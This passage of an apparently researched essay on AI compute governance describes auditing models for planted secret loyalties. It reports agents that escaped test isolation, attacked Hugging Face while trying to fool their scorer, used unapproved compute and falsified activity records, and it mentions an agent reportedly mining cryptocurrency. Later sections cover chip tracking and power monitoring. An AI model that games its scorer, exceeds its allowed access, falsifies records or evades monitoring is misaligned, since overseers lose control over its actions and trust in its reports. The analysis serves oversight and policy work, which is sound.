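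Banerjee thinks auditors could check everyone a model might be loyal to. He counts about 25 high-priority names, such as company leaders and senior officials of hostile states, and up to 2,000 more if technical insiders are included. At 150 answers each, 2,000 names would require 300,000 answers, which would cost a large developer little. Recognising a real loyalty among those answers is harder. Lamerton and Roger knew which loyalty they had planted and checked suspicious answers by hand. In versions of the model trained on a much smaller share of planted examples, 150 answers exposed the loyalty once or not at all.

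Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor that read samples of the data identified planted conversations even when they made up about 3% of it, though false alarms became more common as the share fell.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested a wider range of behaviours. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58% when it also had the best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to complete. Tools for inspecting the model's internal workings did less well.

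The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool succeeded up to 87% of the time on some models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour. It gave little or no help with models trained on example conversations and then given the more effective training against confessing. A competent attacker would presumably choose a method that is hard to detect.

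AuditBench could make auditing look easier or harder than it is. The investigating agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. But every model in the test had a hidden behaviour, and the agent knew there was one to find. A real auditor has to avoid flagging models that have no hidden behaviour, and ten guesses per model would produce many false positives.

Access to training data helped most in detecting planted loyalties in the experiments that tested such access. But a senior insider who could plant a loyalty may also decide who sees the data.

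Governments can partly avoid this problem by having models from several developers check each other's work, since one person is unlikely to have planted the same loyalty in all of them. Banerjee recommends this but doubts it will be enough, because he thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the rest. He also suggests monitoring what employees ask AI researchers to do, since a plotter would probably need their help and would have to ask for it. He isn't confident that the leading companies have the necessary monitoring.

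### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

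Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to fool the software that scored them, and they shared their work in more than 70,000 messages and files. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and that they recognised the attack was outside their assignments. One agent coordinated much of the work and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments between agents.

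Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been using OpenAI's chips for days on work that nobody had approved. Until OpenAI found out, this was covert capture of compute, even though the agents were apparently trying to get a passing score.

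METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These categories vary widely in seriousness, and faking a result doesn't give an agent any extra compute.

A reported incident at Alibaba would be more directly relevant if confirmed. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers, describes an agent called ROME, and press accounts claim that during training the agent diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency without instructions. Engineers can check how much computing each isolated test environment uses on the training platform, which might reveal such a diversion. Outside investigators would also need to rule out a human intruder before treating the case as good evidence about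 AI.

### Using chips without permission and keeping them

Unauthorised access usually ends when the operator notices and closes an account or stops a job. None of these cases is known to have led to lasting control, in which the captor can keep using the chips after the owner tries to cut off access. Edinburgh could take ARCHER offline, and the July attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended early on 12 July.

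They also did not investigate a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI described in a conference talk. That incident might reveal more than the attack on another company about whether agents could keep control of compute.

An AI system that copied its weights elsewhere would still need chips to run on. A terabyte of weights would fill the memory of at least 13 H100s. If each cost $3 an hour to rent, one copy would cost about $340,000 a year, and the system would have to earn the money, steal computing time or persuade somebody to pay. This is possible, but running thousands of agents for years would leave a long trail of bills or unexplained chip use.

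For now, a small group of senior insiders seems more likely than an AI system to gain lasting control of a large amount of compute, because a chief executive already has some of what an AI system would need. The company pays for the chips, and the staff who could stop a suspicious job may report to the person who ordered it.

### Safeguards inside companies

A company can separate duties so that no one person can request a computing job, approve it and edit its record, and it can require joint approval for large runs. These controls would make it hard to train a frontier model secretly, but a joint-approval rule for jobs above 10,000 chips would not cover a job that used 330.

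An auditor with complete records could catch smaller jobs by comparing the hours that chips were busy with the hours that approved jobs should have taken. The comparison would work poorly for jobs hidden inside an approved project, unless someone who understood the project also looked at what the chips were doing.

The people and systems under suspicion must also be unable to change the records. In the July incident, agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the activity records that Wijk and colleagues examined, though only on a small scale. An executive could replace the person who keeps the records. Companies that rent compute have some protection, because the cloud provider holds separate records. A company that owns its data centres could send copies of its records to its board or an outside auditor.

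Joint approval is much less useful if AI agents give it, because two copies of the same model would share any secret loyalty. The second approval should come from a person or another developer's model.

Outside evaluators can look for problems that a company's own staff might miss or feel unable to report. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable.

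OpenAI also decided which events the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. But they acknowledge that some of their editing decisions were affected by worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Evaluators who depend on an invitation can be useful after an accident, but they are a weak check on the executives who invite them.

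METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. That access would also help auditors search for secret loyalties. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent incidents like the July attack as agents become more capable.

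### Would spreading compute out help?

Spreading one company's chips across ten sites makes them harder to destroy with drones, but the same administrators can still control all of them. Dividing compute among more owners protects better against a covert takeover, because a plotter at one company would control a smaller share and face more rivals.

But having more owners also means more insiders and more targets for foreign hackers. Suppose each company has a 1% chance per year of an insider secretly taking control of some of its compute, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 5% with five companies and about 39% with fifty. Each incident would involve less compute on average, though even a small owner might have the few hundred chips needed to run thousands of agents.

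Dispersal is therefore a weaker defence against smaller-scale misuse, such as a secret hacking campaign, than against a coup that depends on having far more AI than anyone else. Governments could get some of the same protection without moving any chips by buying models from several developers and making sure that no company or agency has sole access to the most capable system.

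## Can hidden computing capacity be found?

Insiders misuse chips that their employer can count, but a foreign government could keep a whole data centre secret or run forbidden work in a known one. To rule this out, an outsider has to find undeclared facilities, account for the chips, and check what known facilities are doing. Each of these tasks helps little with the others. Satellite images can show a cooling tower but not the chips' serial numbers, and even a complete register of chips wouldn't show what they are used for.

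*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) applies a similar division to eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that warns of threats to humanity's survival. They conclude that finding hidden facilities is the task most likely to fail, because the other two tasks start from chips that somebody already knows about.

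### What a data centre looks like from above

A very large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the usual signs: a huge hall with a flat, pale roof, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators along the walls, and clusters of cooling towers with large round fans. Most of these are visible in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres. A warehouse can have an equally big roof, but it has loading bays where a data centre has power and cooling equipment.

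Building permits and company documents help researchers decide where to look, and images then show whether construction has taken place. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with the companies' announcements and found inconsistencies, so it advises against relying on documents alone.

Searching a whole country is harder than watching a known site. Commercial images cost at least $15 per square kilometre, so photographing all of China once would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that, or use its own satellites, but it would then have to pick out the data centres from millions of other buildings.

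How well this works depends on size, mainly because smaller sites need less distinctive cooling equipment. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rarely on a building this small (about 2,000 square metres) |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
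| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

They conclude that satellites can find most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents but are much less likely to find smaller ones. The evidence for this limit is thin. It comes from one researcher's image-recognition program, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, and there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

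The limit also depends on power, so the amount of compute that fits below it varies with the chip. According to Epoch AI's figures, 10 megawatts could run 6,900 H100s or enough newer Blackwell chips to equal 12,000 H100s, but only about 4,800 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site. Smuggled Nvidia chips are therefore easier to hide than the same amount of Chinese-made compute.

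Electricity records can help find hidden data centres, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories have equally steady loads. The US government has identified 137 mining sites in the United States, and the largest draw up to 500 megawatts. An investigator also needs the electricity company's cooperation, so this method is better suited to a government searching its own territory, such as Malaysia, than to the United States searching China. A site with its own power station does not appear in the electricity company's records, but its gas turbines and exhaust stacks are visible from above.

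### Why a missing owner doesn't prove a hidden site

Public research has located only a small part of the world's AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI identified the sites that house about 3 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. They call the units chips, but the total matches Epoch's count in H100-equivalents. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a broader search could find more.

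Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Those 3.4 million chips are not necessarily hidden. A university or regional cloud company that bought 500 chips may not appear in the sales figures and press reports that Epoch relies on, even if its data centre is publicly listed. Other chips may be in a warehouse or on a ship, and some of the gap may be an error in the estimated total.

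At least 12.7 million of the chips have an owner in Epoch's data but no site on its list. Nearly all of them are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres, but the ownership data isn't enough to confirm that.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the unattributed chips but leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if no known company is hiding a site, perhaps on its government's behalf. They also accept that a state determined to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might succeed, though they think hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult.

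Other governments would have a fair chance of noticing a secret site large enough to train a frontier model, but a site that only runs finished models could be small enough to pass for a supermarket.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

A government that can't find every data centre could try to track the chips from the factory. This is practical for new chips because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would register each chip when it is made and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If no new chips could be diverted, inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

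Such a register would cover a larger share of the world's AI compute as the stock grew. If the stock kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, chips made before the register began would provide a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. But a few thousand of those older chips would still be enough for most military purposes. The register would also need China's cooperation, since SMIC makes Huawei's chips outside American control.

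Inspectors could detect missing chips in a data centre by checking a random sample. If 5% of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Finding a 0.5% loss with the same confidence would take about 600 checks. This works only if the operator doesn't know in advance which chips the inspectors will ask to see and doesn't have time to borrow replacements.

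### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification is a technical check of where a chip is operating. In the version that relies on signal delay, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so

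maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip and gets a reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre in southern Malaysia. The round trip to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can't shorten this time, though they can delay the reply.

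A fast answer therefore proves that the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has copied its key. A slow answer may only mean that the network is congested or the route is indirect. No answer is even harder to interpret, because the chip could be in China, broken, in storage, or on a secure network with no internet connection. The method is also too coarse to identify a building, and near a border it may not show which country the chip is in.

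Above all, location verification doesn't show who is using a chip, so it would help against smuggling but do nothing about remote access.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges signal checks, followed by physical inspections of suspicious cases, to be the most practical approach. CSET expects them to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, and considers their own cost "feasible but non-trivial". It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands. Otherwise, each reseller in a chain could claim that the next one had it.

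### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia offers customers optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*. An honest operator might use it to manage chips across several sites, but a smuggler has no reason to switch it on. Nvidia opposes a law that would make location checks compulsory and require companies to report diversion. In October 2026 it called the diversion discovered so far insignificant compared with China's existing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Epoch AI's median estimate, however, implies that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute.

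Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the claim, and he says the representatives never put it in writing. But Nvidia's existing software makes it hard to argue that the basic idea of tracking chips can't work.

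The bill may not lead to signal checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and periodic audits of the buyer's site would count as one. Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, rightly objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so an operator could prepare for the inspectors.

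Supporters want to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate text was still the one from its Armed Services Committee. The Senate version includes the Chip Security Act, which the Trump administration has not endorsed, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In late November Reuters reported that the final bill might include the act and that Congress was expected to vote in December. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still pushing for stricter chip controls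 in the defence bill, so the act was not yet law.

China worries that a chip able to report its location might contain a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to control it or read its data. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors. A chip doesn't need a back door to answer a location signal, and the bill would not let anyone switch a chip off. But Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027, under which an advanced chip would have to confirm that it had a valid licence before connecting. A foreign army could reasonably refuse to depend on such a chip. Even a record of locations alone would help an enemy choose which data centres to attack.

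### What a power meter can detect

Once inspectors know about a data centre, they may want to check whether it is training a model or only running one. Access to the software would reveal trade or military secrets, and the operator could falsify what the inspectors saw. A power meter on the supply cable does not read the data being processed, and it can stay under the inspectors' control.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for a rhythm in power use that distinguishes training from inference. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results. Each cycle takes about a second, and power use rises and falls with it. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times. The training rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so Kimpson and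 colleagues use a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that tracks a changing frequency.

The method for detecting training runs from power use was tested on simulated readings from a data centre whose main job was either training or inference, with smaller training jobs in the background. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test, which looks for a fixed frequency, caught 98% of runs when the rhythm of the power use was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, far more than ordinary electricity billing requires.

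Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent data centre, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Inspectors would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone, and Kimpson and colleagues show how to do this over a day or longer. An operator can lower the detection rate by disguising its training, but this takes extra compute.

The main weakness is that all the power readings came from a model. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements, but they had to construct the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with a real data centre. Innocent work can also have a regular rhythm, for example when an operator processes a large batch of documents overnight. And if an agreement allowed small training runs, inspectors would have to work out whether a rhythm came from a permitted run.

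Measuring how much computation took place is harder. A companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), measured the energy used by Nvidia's A100. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data, so the same amount of energy could power a small number of operations or a much larger one. Even when inspectors knew the format of the declared work, power measurements couldn't rule out hidden work equal to between 0.41 and 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the worst case. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format.) Further checks and assumptions reduced this to 0.059, but one of the checks relies on the chip's clock speed, which inspectors can't yet read reliably.

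Those results are for single chips, and nobody has extended them to a whole data centre. If the best case held at that scale, a site with 10,000 chips could still hide the work of 590. Under favourable assumptions, 330 chips would be enough to run ten thousand agents. A meter also can't distinguish a model that selects targets from one that answers customers' questions, since both tasks are inference.

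### What an arms agreement would need

An agreement to limit military AI would need a declaration of existing chips and sites, a register of new chips, inspections, and a way to look for undeclared sites. How well that search has to work depends on what the agreement bans. Some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above a certain number of operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s is about the largest that satellites might miss. The table shows how long such a site, running at 30% of its peak speed, would take to reach three of those limits.

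| Ban on training runs above | Time for the hidden site to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 10.6 years |
| 10^25 operations | 39 days |
| 10^24 operations | 4 days |

Present methods could probably support the highest limit but not the lower ones. One proposal would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, which no satellite could find. Even the highest limit would become less useful over time. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over four years. The hidden site could then train it in 39 days.

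A ban on particular military uses would be even harder to verify, because inspectors would have to examine software, data or users, and armed forces guard all three.

Governments would probably demand an exemption for military sites. Koopmanschap and Barten leave sovereignty out of their analysis but acknowledge that it may be a tighter limit than technology. A complete exemption would defeat an agreement about military strength, since a government could move any forbidden work onto a base. It would also cover a lot of compute if the Pentagon gets the $29.5 billion it wants for hardened, classified data centres.

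Earlier arms agreements have allowed inspections of military sites. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice almost anywhere, though the host country can cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. New START inspectors could count warheads without learning how they worked, and inspectors under a compute agreement could count chips in much the same way.

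A workable compromise might be to give each country's armed forces a quota of chips that inspectors could count but not monitor. With a quota of 10,000 chips, secretly training a frontier model would be very slow, but most other military uses would still be possible. At larger sites, militaries could accept power meters, which reveal less than an inspector inside the building.

The Chip Security Act would not provide this because it covers only American chips that go abroad. It exempts data centres in the United States, military or civilian, and has no effect on chips that Huawei makes for itself. China is unlikely to let an American agency locate the PLA's chips without a matching right to locate the Pentagon's. Each side would also need to take apart and test the other's meters to check that they record only what the agreement allows.
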